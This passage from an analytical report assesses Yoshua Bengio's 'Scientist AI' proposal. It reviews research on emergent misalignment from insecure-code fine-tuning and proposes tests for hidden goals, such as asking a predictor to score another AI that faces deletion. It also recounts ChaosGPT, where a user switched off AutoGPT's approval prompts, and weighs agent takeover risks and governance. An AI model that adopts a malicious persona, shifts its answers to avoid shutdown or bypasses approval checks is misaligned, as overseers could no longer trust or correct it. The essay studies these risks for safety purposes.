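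The fine-tuning used a fixed dataset and rewarded only the prediction of its text. No one deployed the model during training or scored it on what its code did. This step alone therefore broadly satisfies the rule that training must ignore consequences, yet the resulting model behaved badly in situations its training examples did not cover. GPT-4o had already been through pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning may only have brought out tendencies the model already had. That is limited reassurance, because LawZero intends to use much the same raw text, including the writing of villains, fraudsters and propagandists.

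The likely reply is that the model had learned to imitate a character. Someone who secretly hands out unsafe code is probably malicious, and a model trained to write like that person may also answer questions like them. Betley and colleagues' control experiment supports this. When the user explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, the same code no longer produced broad misalignment, so the effect depended on what the code implied about its author.

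In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

Contextualization is meant to prevent this. The dataset would record that a particular assistant sent a particular user a piece of code. To explain the record, the Explainer might propose that the code has a security vulnerability and that its author is careless or malicious. Both statements could be true, and learning them should make the predictor better at spotting unsafe code.

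The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on contextualization. If emergent misalignment comes from imitation, ignoring consequences does not prevent it, and the protection depends on the network distinguishing "this author would say x" from "x is true". Mislabelled records are a particular worry. Suppose the software that prepares the data marks 6,000 false statements as observed facts. The predictor then has no author to attribute them to. It might learn only those errors, or something broader about which statements count as true, much as GPT-4o learned more than bad coding.

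No published experiment seems to repeat Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning with contextualized data. The closest evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt includes an explicit instruction to produce the bad behaviour, so the model need not infer a bad character from it. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the behaviour from spreading but can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

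Earlier researchers put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, which made a model less likely to bring up the documents' claims elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues left the marker out because they wanted the claims to affect behaviour. This suggests that a simple label can change how far a text's influence spreads. Contextualization is harder, because a predictor should use a document as evidence without repeating its claims or ignoring them.

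### What a test of Scientist AI would need

In April 2026, Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. LawZero could use the new method to train small models, of under 10 billion parameters, from scratch. It could also continue training a strong existing model on contextualized data with the new objective. He hoped the model would become more honest as this fine-tuning went on, without becoming less capable. He agreed that an early version would be "scrappy" and would probably not meet the theorem's conditions.

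LawZero does not appear to have published results from either experiment by early December 2026. The existing experiments therefore test Bengio's explanation of what goes wrong in other models, but not whether his method avoids it.

A convincing test would begin by training at least three models of the same size on the same raw text with the same computing power. The first would learn by ordinary next-word prediction, the second by next-word prediction on contextualized text, and the third by the full method. If the second model turned out as honest as the third, most of the method's effect on honesty would come from the labels, and other developers could adopt them cheaply.

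The researchers could then test for goals by changing the consequences of an answer while keeping the evidence the same. They could easily adapt the shutdown experiments by having the predictor estimate another AI's test score twice, once with a note that a score below 60 will lead to that AI's deletion and once with a note that the score will have no consequences. The two estimates should be the same. The researchers could also borrow Højmark and colleagues' design and train two copies of the predictor, one on documents saying that its graders like alarming flood forecasts and the other on documents saying that they like reassuring ones. This training should not change either copy's forecast for a given storm.

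To test for emergent misalignment, they could add Betley and colleagues' insecure code to the training data, contextualized for the models that use that format, and then ask factual questions about unrelated subjects. A good result for Scientist AI would mean little unless the model trained by ordinary prediction fails at least some of these tests, because otherwise the models may be too small to show the problem.

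Even if none of 300 independent pairs of questions revealed a shift, the true rate of such shifts could still be as high as about 1%, far above the probabilities in the theorem. The test would also miss a predictor that distorted its answers only in circumstances nobody had thought to try. But a large shift would be strong evidence against the method, and a test at this scale would take few resources.

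Researchers could use the same three models to test whether honesty reduces capability, by comparing the models' accuracy on questions about events and experiments from after their training data ends. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would be more useful than doing it once, because it would show how any loss in accuracy changes with size. If the full method were 2 points less accurate with one billion parameters and 1 point less accurate with eight billion, a developer might expect the loss to shrink further in a larger model. If the loss instead grew from 1 point to 4, that would suggest that Scientist AI might fall behind as models get larger.

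## Measurements of what prediction and agent training each contribute

Nobody appears to have trained a predictor of the proposed kind at the scale of the leading models, so nobody can yet compare one with an agent of the same size. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave much of the empirical testing to future work. When the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power to the project in July 2026, LawZero (2026) said this computing power would be essential to training the core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero had about 25 researchers at the time. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, about what Bengio had hoped for but well short of the billions he thinks full-scale training would cost.

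The evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it compares existing models before and after the training that makes them useful as assistants and agents. A base model, which has only been pretrained, stands in for the predictor, but it is an imperfect substitute because it predicts what people write rather than what is true. Some results help compare agents with an oracle on its own, others with a person who uses an oracle, and others with a scaffolded predictor.

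### One attempt and many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

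1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. On average, it solves 2% of them at the first attempt and about 92% within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 60% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three. The trained model solves 42% on average at the first attempt, but it never solves more than 70%, however many attempts it gets.

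Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version with 128 attempts each. During one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell.

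A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in one set. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. The researchers concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

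For an oracle on its own, success at the first attempt matters most, because the person asking wants one answer. Reinforcement learning improves first-attempt success a great deal, and an oracle without it would need another way to make up the difference. A scaffolded predictor can make many attempts, but it then has to recognise the right one. Pass@k in effect measures success with a perfect checker. A proof checker comes close to this, and a good set of software tests can too, but nothing similar exists for a plan to cure a disease. Suppose 2 of 128 attempts are right, and an imperfect checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept about six wrong answers along with the two right ones, so an accepted answer has only a 24% chance of being right. Making 128 attempts also takes far more computation than making one.

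### Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites a formal argument that reinforcement learning only selects among a model's existing abilities. If a model never produces a correct answer, the algorithm has nothing to reward and cannot improve the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that this limits standard training, but argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can improve a model further.

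Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a hard problem. It will effectively never succeed, so practising on that problem teaches it nothing. If practice on easier problems raises the chance to one in a thousand, the model will sometimes succeed, and training can reinforce those successes. The base model's abilities therefore limit which problems it can learn from at first, but may not limit what it can eventually learn to solve.

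A small experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to both sides. The researchers took 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the apparent gain from short training runs came from putting answers in the required format. But when the researchers continued a run for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% on a lenient measure. This is a real gain in reasoning, though it does not show that the base model was incapable of solving the newly solved problems.

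Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the particular choices that account for the gain. They had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, and at each word they compared its favourite next word with that of a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two disagreed at about 4% of positions. The researchers then tried several ways of intervening:

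| Who writes the solution | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite word at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's favourite word at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

When the base model borrowed about one word in 25 from the trained model, it recovered 90.5% of the benefit of reinforcement learning. The base model continued from those words, so they changed much of what followed, and its solutions became almost twice as long. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

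This supports the view that most of the skill in these solutions comes from prediction, but the decisive words still came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues could not get the same benefit from the base model alone. Making it favour its more probable solutions brought no consistent gain on the competition problems, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed words. This is mildly discouraging for a scaffolded predictor, since a programmer might write simple rules like these into a scaffold, though a more elaborate scaffold might do better.

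A predictor might instead learn the decisive choices from records. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to predict the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the learning model could solve. Because the learning model needs no reward, distillation fits Bengio's suggestion that a predictor could learn from the recorded actions of agents. But the stronger model must be trained first, and if only reinforcement learning can produce new methods, predictors could learn those methods only after agents had found them. The learning model might also pick up the stronger model's goals, unless contextualization prevents it.

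All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems, and most tested them on problems that can be solved with a single written answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might still produce new abilities through longer training or repeated interaction with an environment. Companies now use both to train agents, so a limit found on mathematics problems in 2025 may not apply to an agent that has practised using a computer.

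### What agent training does to prediction

Training a model to act may also make it worse at predicting. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting vs. Acting* by comparing base Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. A model that gives each of those words a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

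The tuned models were worse at predicting text from nine collections, including news, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. They were also worse at predicting conversations with assistants, which are much closer to what they were tuned to produce. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, but the tuned ones still did not catch up, so a little more training in prediction was not enough to restore the lost ability.

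Li and colleagues suggest that an agent has to make its own future behaviour predictable, because it cannot carry out a long plan without knowing roughly what it will do later. They found signs of such planning in the tuned models' writing. In 100 answers from these models to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrase (a token is a word or part of one) appeared in about 60% of the answers to a prompt. The tuned models seemed to follow an outline, whereas the base models' answers went in many directions. An agent benefits from settling on one way to continue a text, but a predictor has to keep track of all the ways it might continue. If this conflict is fundamental, the best system might combine an agent with a separate predictor, as Li and colleagues propose.

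Later studies found similar losses in newer models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predict human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The gap was somewhat larger for models trained to reason than for ordinary assistants. It also widened over successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, even as the base models improved.

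*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce random answers with stated frequencies. A model that should answer "heads" half the time but does so 80% of the time has an error of 0.3. Instruction tuning raised the average error by 0.15 in a Llama model, 0.26 in a Mistral model and 0.34 in a Qwen model. The Mistral model's developers describe its tuning as supervised training without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. Further training does not always increase the error. In one family, extra pretraining on code reduced it from 0.20 to 0.17, while tuning the same base model to follow instructions raised it to 0.54.

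At least part of the loss can be repaired. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning 12 models on artificial exercises in which they had to match a mathematical distribution. The models became much better at matching kinds of distribution they had not practised on, and the improvement carried over to ordinary language. A developer might therefore train an agent and then restore some of what the training had damaged, which weakens the case for a fundamental conflict. It does not remove the conflict that Li and colleagues described, because producing answers with the right frequencies is a narrower skill than predicting any text.

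These results mainly concern the oracle on its own, and they support keeping the predictor separate from the agent. They are weaker evidence about how well either would estimate the truth. A tuned model might be worse than a base model at guessing a journalist's next word but better at judging whether the article is correct. Predicting people better also does not make a base model better at designing a bridge.

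### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests truth estimation more directly. The forecaster gives a probability that something will happen, and later events show whether it did. How developers train a model to forecast affects whether it reports its uncertainty honestly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that rewarding a model only for being right can make its confidence less reliable even as its accuracy improves.

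For example, suppose a model estimates that an election candidate has a 60% chance of winning. If the reward depends only on naming the winner, it is the same whether the model reports 60% or 99% confidence. Under the squared penalty from the bank example, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.39 for one of 99%, so the model does better by reporting its actual estimate.

Developers now use such penalties in reinforcement learning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey, mentions a model with 14 billion parameters that matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a similar result for an open model that learned to search for evidence by training on about 2,100 questions. The model scored 0.254 on a variant of the squared penalty, where lower is better, slightly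 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. It beat the other Claude and Gemini models in the test by 0.019 to 0.032, and each of its forecasts cost about 5% as much as one from the leading models.

A small amount of training for accuracy brought a cheap model level with a much more expensive one, which matters more for Bengio's proposal than the gap of 0.002. That gap is too small to matter much, and Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so the result does not mean that the small model would beat the best systems of December 2026. Training also reduced the small model's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated probabilities and how often events happened. The error fell from 0.170 to 0.103 in a version that could neither search nor see market prices, which is the version closest to an oracle on its own. The version that searches is closer to a scaffolded predictor, and after training it made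 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8.

These cases used reinforcement learning, but the model was rewarded for accurate estimates about events that were already over, so it had no reason to try to influence them. A learned search component could satisfy Bengio and colleagues' rule that tool use must be judged by how much it improves prediction. Other systems, such as Xu et al.'s FutureWorld, forecast open questions and receive their reward once the questions are settled. That could bring back the incentive to make forecasts come true.

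*Do Your Own Research* compares AI models only with one another, so its scores don't show whether the best of them would beat expert human forecasters. Xu et al. note that nobody has tested whether one model, trained on tens of thousands of questions drawn from the news, would do as well in an expert tournament. They also warn that rewarding only the final outcome can teach a model to repeat base rates, the historical frequencies of events. Such forecasts may be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide how to respond to a particular event, such as a current bank run.

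A win over the experts would show that machines can be very good at forecasting, the part of the work that Bengio wants the predictor to do. It would not settle whether an oracle can match an agent, because the competing models had all been trained in ways that a Scientist AI would not be, and forecasting doesn't test whether a model can carry anything out.

### Choosing experiments for others to run

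Scientific work also requires choosing what to test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from the skill of running experiments. They gave a model eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best expert attempt on each task.

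Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. At that rate, it would need 100 hours of computing to reach a result that took the best expert 230. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This arrangement resembles the one Bengio proposes for science, in which a predictor recommends experiments and something else performs them. It is most relevant to the scaffolded predictor, with the coding agent as part of the scaffold. It is also relevant to a person with an oracle, because a human engineer could replace the coding agent, though more slowly. The system that chose the experiments did not have to run them, and it still beat the best human judgement in the comparison. This is evidence that a system can choose experiments well without doing everything itself.

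But Opus 5.5 had been trained as an agent, and its judgement may come partly from practice in running programs, seeing them fail and trying again. The test therefore shows that a model can still choose well when separated from the equipment during use, but not that it could learn to do so without training on the results of its own actions. A predictor would have to learn this judgement from records of other people's experiments, or calculate the expected information from each possible test.

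The comparison with human experts also leaves out an important competitor, an agent that both chooses and runs the experiments. Such an agent might notice something odd halfway through and change course, while the arrangement in *TasteVal* passes everything through a separate coding agent. Beating experts is little evidence of how much efficiency is lost by dividing the work this way. AI research is also a favourable field, because a computer can run the experiments and report the results in numbers. A fixed agent would have more trouble replacing a biologist who had to decide whether a cell culture looked unhealthy.

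### Completing paid work

An oracle has less of an advantage on tasks that require a finished piece of work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

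By Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 met a professional standard on about 21% of freelance projects, even though it chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since the two tests cover different kinds of work. Still, the results suggest that good judgement about what to do next is not enough to finish a job, and that a scaffolded predictor with excellent judgement could be a mediocre worker.

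The index compares agents with professionals and includes no predictor of the proposed kind. An oracle on its own could hardly take part unless the finished product was a text answer. A freelancer using an oracle might well meet the standard every time, but the index does not measure how much time the oracle would save. The index is most useful as a target for scaffolded predictors, which would have to complete about 40% of projects to match the best agent of November 2026.

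It is hard to say how much of the rise came from agent training, because newer models also had more pretraining, better software around them and more time to think. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* makes a similar observation about coding. The research group METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can attempt with some hope of success, and that length seems to have grown faster since the first reasoning model, which the essay calls "roughly, the first model trained as an agent". That timing fits the view that agent training adds a great deal, but a reasoning model also spends more computation on each answer, and a scaffold could let a predictor do the same.

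The essay also points out that a simple scaffold that follows a script can fail when a website changes or when the fifth step of a research plan shows that more research is needed. A scaffold that queries the predictor about what to do after each observation avoids this, but depends on good predictions about the effects of actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) notes that standard pretraining teaches a model how text continues but does not directly train it to predict what an action will change. Tests of a base model may therefore underestimate what a predictor trained on records of actions and their results could do.

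Small differences in such predictions can matter a great deal over a long project. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, all of which must go right, and mistakes are independent. An agent that finishes 2.5% of such projects gets each step right about 93% of the time, and one that finishes 41.3% gets each step right a little over 98% of the time. A scaffolded predictor that got each step right 96% of the time would finish only 13%. A system that can recover from a wrong step will finish more projects than this calculation predicts.

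## What happened to earlier question-answering models once they were released

Nobody has released a predictor of the kind Bengio proposes, but since 2020 companies have released many models that began as text predictors, and users have been free to build agents from them. The results are a partial test of whether a question-answering AI remains one after release, and of how well it performs when built into an agent.

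### From GPT-3 to AutoGPT

In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a text predictor with 175 billion parameters, as an online service. It answered a question only if the prompt made an answer the most likely continuation. Within about a month, the developer Sharif Shameem had connected it to a program that built simple web pages. The user described a page, GPT-3 wrote the code, and the program ran it. This took two worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Shameem's program was a wrapper around GPT-3, but it was hardly an agent because it stopped after a single pass.

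In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further on example answers and ratings from about 40 contractors. The extra training took roughly 2% of the computing used for the original training, and raters preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4's release. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 write a plan, choose a command such as searching the web or saving a file, read the result and choose again. This was a rougher version of the query-and-choose loop, because GPT-4 proposed one action at a time instead of scoring several. At about the same time, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, which needed only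 about a hundred lines of code.

By default, AutoGPT asked for the user's approval before each step. In April 2023 an anonymous user turned off these approval requests, gave the program the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested, posted about it on Twitter and got no further. AutoGPT often disappointed people with ordinary goals because it tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task. On WebArena, a July 2023 test with 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%.

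ChaosGPT was harmless mainly because its model was not good enough. Anyone can run the same loop with a better model by changing a line or two of code, so there is little reason to expect future versions to be harmless too.

### Where the later gains came from

Companies soon took over the work of connecting models to tools. OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT in March 2023, and in June it released models trained to write commands that other programs could carry out. Test scores from the next two years roughly show how much of the improvement came from better wrappers and how much from training.

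In October 2024, the research agent AgentOccam raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on WebArena from 16.5% to 43.1% without further training, by simplifying the web pages given to the model and the commands available to it. Three months later, OpenAI's Operator, whose model was trained with reinforcement learning to use a computer, scored 58.1%. The comparison is loose because Operator used a newer model and worked from screenshots, but AgentOccam's changes account for more than half of the rise from 16.5% to 58.1%.

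In software engineering, by contrast, the largest gains came with training, though wrappers also helped a great deal. In spring 2024, a wrapper called SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a test of real programming problems from about 1% to 12.5%. Booth reported a score of 71.7% for December 2024, on a filtered set of those problems. Most of that rise came with newer models, and the model that scored 71.7% had been through extensive reinforcement learning.

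By 2026 companies were selling finished agents to the public. Meta offered Muse, and OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, on 29 September (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, according to *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026). OpenAI unveiled Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model over safety concerns. Dots work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*), and both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to a cheaper subscription, citing improved efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Demand for these products does not show how reliable they are, and even the best agent in the Remote Labor Index fell short of a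 professional on more than half of the index's projects.

### How far the history applies to Scientist AI

The history of earlier models is strong evidence that people will turn a useful question-answering model into an agent. They began within weeks of release, and the early loops needed little skill and no access to the weights. Such loops do not depend on how the model was trained, so there is no reason to expect Scientist AI to be an exception.

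The history of these models is weaker evidence about capability than about whether a question-answering AI can be kept from becoming an agent. GPT-3 predicted only text, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human ratings, so neither shows how well a predictor trained on actions and their results would do in the same software wrapper that let them act as agents. But companies also paid for agent training when they could have just improved the wrappers, which suggests they found the training worth the money.

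The original developer can do more than its users to turn a model into an agent. Hobbyists built the first agent loops, but OpenAI had the weights, the computing power and customers who wanted finished work, and it went much further than the hobbyists could. LawZero's nonprofit structure reduces the commercial pressure on LawZero to do the same. A company that adopted LawZero's method would still face that pressure, and could respond by training the predictor on the results of its actions.

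### What giving up agents might cost

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much an economy would lose by using AI only as an assistant. The model has one sector that produces goods and services and another that produces ideas, which make all work more productive. In "Tool World", AI never does a job on its own but makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In "Agent World", one AI agent does the work of one to ten people, and agents also conduct research. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can multiply their own numbers as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of both worlds from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time.

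| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy was 3.55 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth pulled that average up. If both economies grew at their median rates, Agent World's would be only about 1.65 times as large. In 2% of the runs, Tool World's economy ended up larger because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The gains were small when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and became very large only when they made up 90% or more.

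Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from the assumptions. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World, and the model assumes that the agents are safe and can replace people without disrupting society. The definitions matter even more for the dispute about oracles, because a scaffolded predictor that did a job without a person would belong in Agent World. The study therefore estimates how much growth is lost by keeping a person in every job, not by keeping goals out of the predictor. If LawZero could build capable guarded agents, they could provide much of the same growth.

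Sytsma also calculated how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for the output lost through 2045. It would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP to a planner with little aversion to risk, and 1.2 times to a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the chance of an extreme boom. Sytsma considers these fairly low thresholds if the alternative carries a risk of human extinction.

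In the median case, bringing forward by one year the date at which agents can multiply is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. A country or company that moves first could expect to keep much of that gain, while everyone would share the added risk. This competition is a large part of why companies and governments might refuse to wait, but Sytsma's model leaves it out because it contains only one economy.

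### LawZero's resources

LawZero started with $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That would have lasted until about the end of 2026. By the April 2026 80,000 Hours interview, it had raised roughly $35 million. That is less than 2% of the cost of a $2 billion model, and $2 billion is at the low end of the "billions" Bengio mentioned.

The commitment from Canada and Germany in September changed this considerably. Bengio put it at more than $200 million in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), and wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more. The commitment is about a tenth of the price of a $2 billion model. It will also pay for an office in Berlin, a larger research team and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300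 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

LawZero may not need to pay for the full-scale model. Bengio hopes a successful small version will persuade companies to train a large one. But a company that did so would own the weights and decide what to build around them.

### Controls outside the model

Training cannot stop people from wrapping a predictor in software that turns it into an agent, so any protection has to come from outside the model. The developer can control access to the weights and restrict which questions the model answers, and governments can require licences or make agreements with one another.

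Keeping the weights on the developer's servers prevents customers from removing the guardrail or retraining the predictor with rewards. Customers can still wrap the predictor in a loop that makes it act as an agent, unless the developer chooses to stop them. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-4, but AutoGPT ran such a loop by sending requests through OpenAI's ordinary paid service. OpenAI could have cut off customers who built these loops, but instead it trained its models to make the loops work better.

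A thief can get around hosted access by stealing the model's weights, and a customer can do so to some extent by training another model on its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on Alpaca, a small model trained on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. They started from a Meta model called LLaMA, whose weights had leaked about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. Alpaca was much weaker than leading models, so copying answers this way is less of a threat than stealing the weights.

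Restricting which questions customers can ask works best when the service is very narrow. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems. Suppose LawZero fixed the list of harms and returned only "allow" or "block". A customer could not replace the harm with a goal of their own, as in the earlier example of a guardrail turned into an agent, and could not tell which of the permitted actions was best. This would stop nearly all attempts by customers to turn the predictor into an agent, but it would also rule out using the predictor for science.

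A service that answers open questions is much harder to restrict. Refusing direct requests for plans would stop casual users and accidental misuse, but a determined user could still piece together a plan by asking factual questions from several accounts. A stricter filter would also be more of a hindrance to a scientist who asks what would happen if a laboratory changed a procedure.

A government could enforce such controls on every developer by requiring a licence to train or run a predictor above a certain size, with conditions on who may use it and how. Companies with property and staff in the country would find this hard to evade, because a training run that costs billions needs a large data centre. Licensing the wrappers would be nearly hopeless, because a wrapper can be as short as a hundred lines of code.

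Licensing would also become less effective as training got cheaper. If the cost of matching a given model fell to a third every year, a $2 billion training run would cost about $8 million after five years. Many more groups could then afford one, including some in countries without a licensing law. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that regulation would be necessary even if a safe method existed, because some companies would still do "the bad thing". He also thinks that a working demonstration would make such rules easier to pass, since governments would no longer fear that safety would make their companies lose the race.

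### If agents arrive first

Controls on Scientist AI would not affect agents that other developers build by other methods. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, and Bengio said in the interview that the agentic version "might take more years than months". Critics expect dangerous agents to exist before then, or to be in use alongside Scientist AI once it arrives. They also think a system that only advises would lose to one that acts, especially in war. An army whose AI fires the weapon itself has an obvious advantage over one whose AI tells soldiers where to aim.

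Some of these critics accept that Scientist AI might be honest and even slightly superhuman, but doubt that this would be enough. In their scenario, a few careful developers ask it whether their plan for building a superintelligence would end in disaster. It gives a probability of 88%, and they stop. Many other people ask it only how to build a superintelligence. Others decide they have to build one before the reckless people do.

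That last decision can seem reasonable to those making it. Suppose a company believes the forecast that its own design has an 88% chance of ending in disaster, and thinks a rival's has a 95% chance. If it is sure that one of them will go ahead and that whoever finishes first will settle the outcome, building its own design appears to lower the risk by 7 percentage points. Both companies could take an enormous risk this way even if they trusted the predictor completely.

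A guardrail could stop an AI from explaining how to build a superintelligence, but people might learn enough from systems with weaker guardrails. An honest forecast would be more useful if it led rivals to make a deal. Companies and governments disagree about how dangerous their plans are, and a prediction they all trusted could settle much of that disagreement. With an 88% chance of a disaster that would kill the winner too, each should prefer that everyone stop. They would still need a way to check that the others had stopped, which the predictor could not provide by itself.

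In the near term, Bengio proposes adding non-agentic guardrails to the agents that companies already have. He told 80,000 Hours that this would reduce the risks somewhat and so allow more time to develop the full system. It would work only while the guardrails kept up with the agents.

### Agreements between countries

Bengio does not claim his method can solve the remaining problem. In the same interview he said that "technical safety is not sufficient" and that countries need agreements about the risks of AI and the power it gives to whoever controls it. Under the simplest treaty he described, countries would develop advanced AI only by safe methods, such as Scientist AI or another with strong assurances. They would not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and they would share its benefits.

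Such a treaty would address the competition that puts any country that waits at a disadvantage. Its members could also fund a full-scale Scientist AI together. Bengio would give control of the most advanced systems to a group of perhaps ten governments, so that one bad government could not take all the power.

Wiblin objected that those governments might together oppress the rest of the world, or that one of them might eventually seize control, whereas a company at least has no army. Bengio replied that the members would have to make clear commitments at the start, and that the group should ideally begin with democracies and later grow to include the whole world. He did not claim this was guaranteed to work.

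A treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, and members could cheat in secret. Bengio therefore wants verification that works even between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. He said changes to software or computer chips might make this possible, but too few people were researching it. Inspectors would probably detect a huge training run more easily than a small program that wraps an existing model, so a treaty would also have to require members to control access to the models they already had.

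In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio recalled that the United States had offered in 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. He did not believe governments were on track to regulate AI sufficiently in time, even though AI companies were asking for regulation. He urged researchers who put safety first to leave those companies, because LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people.
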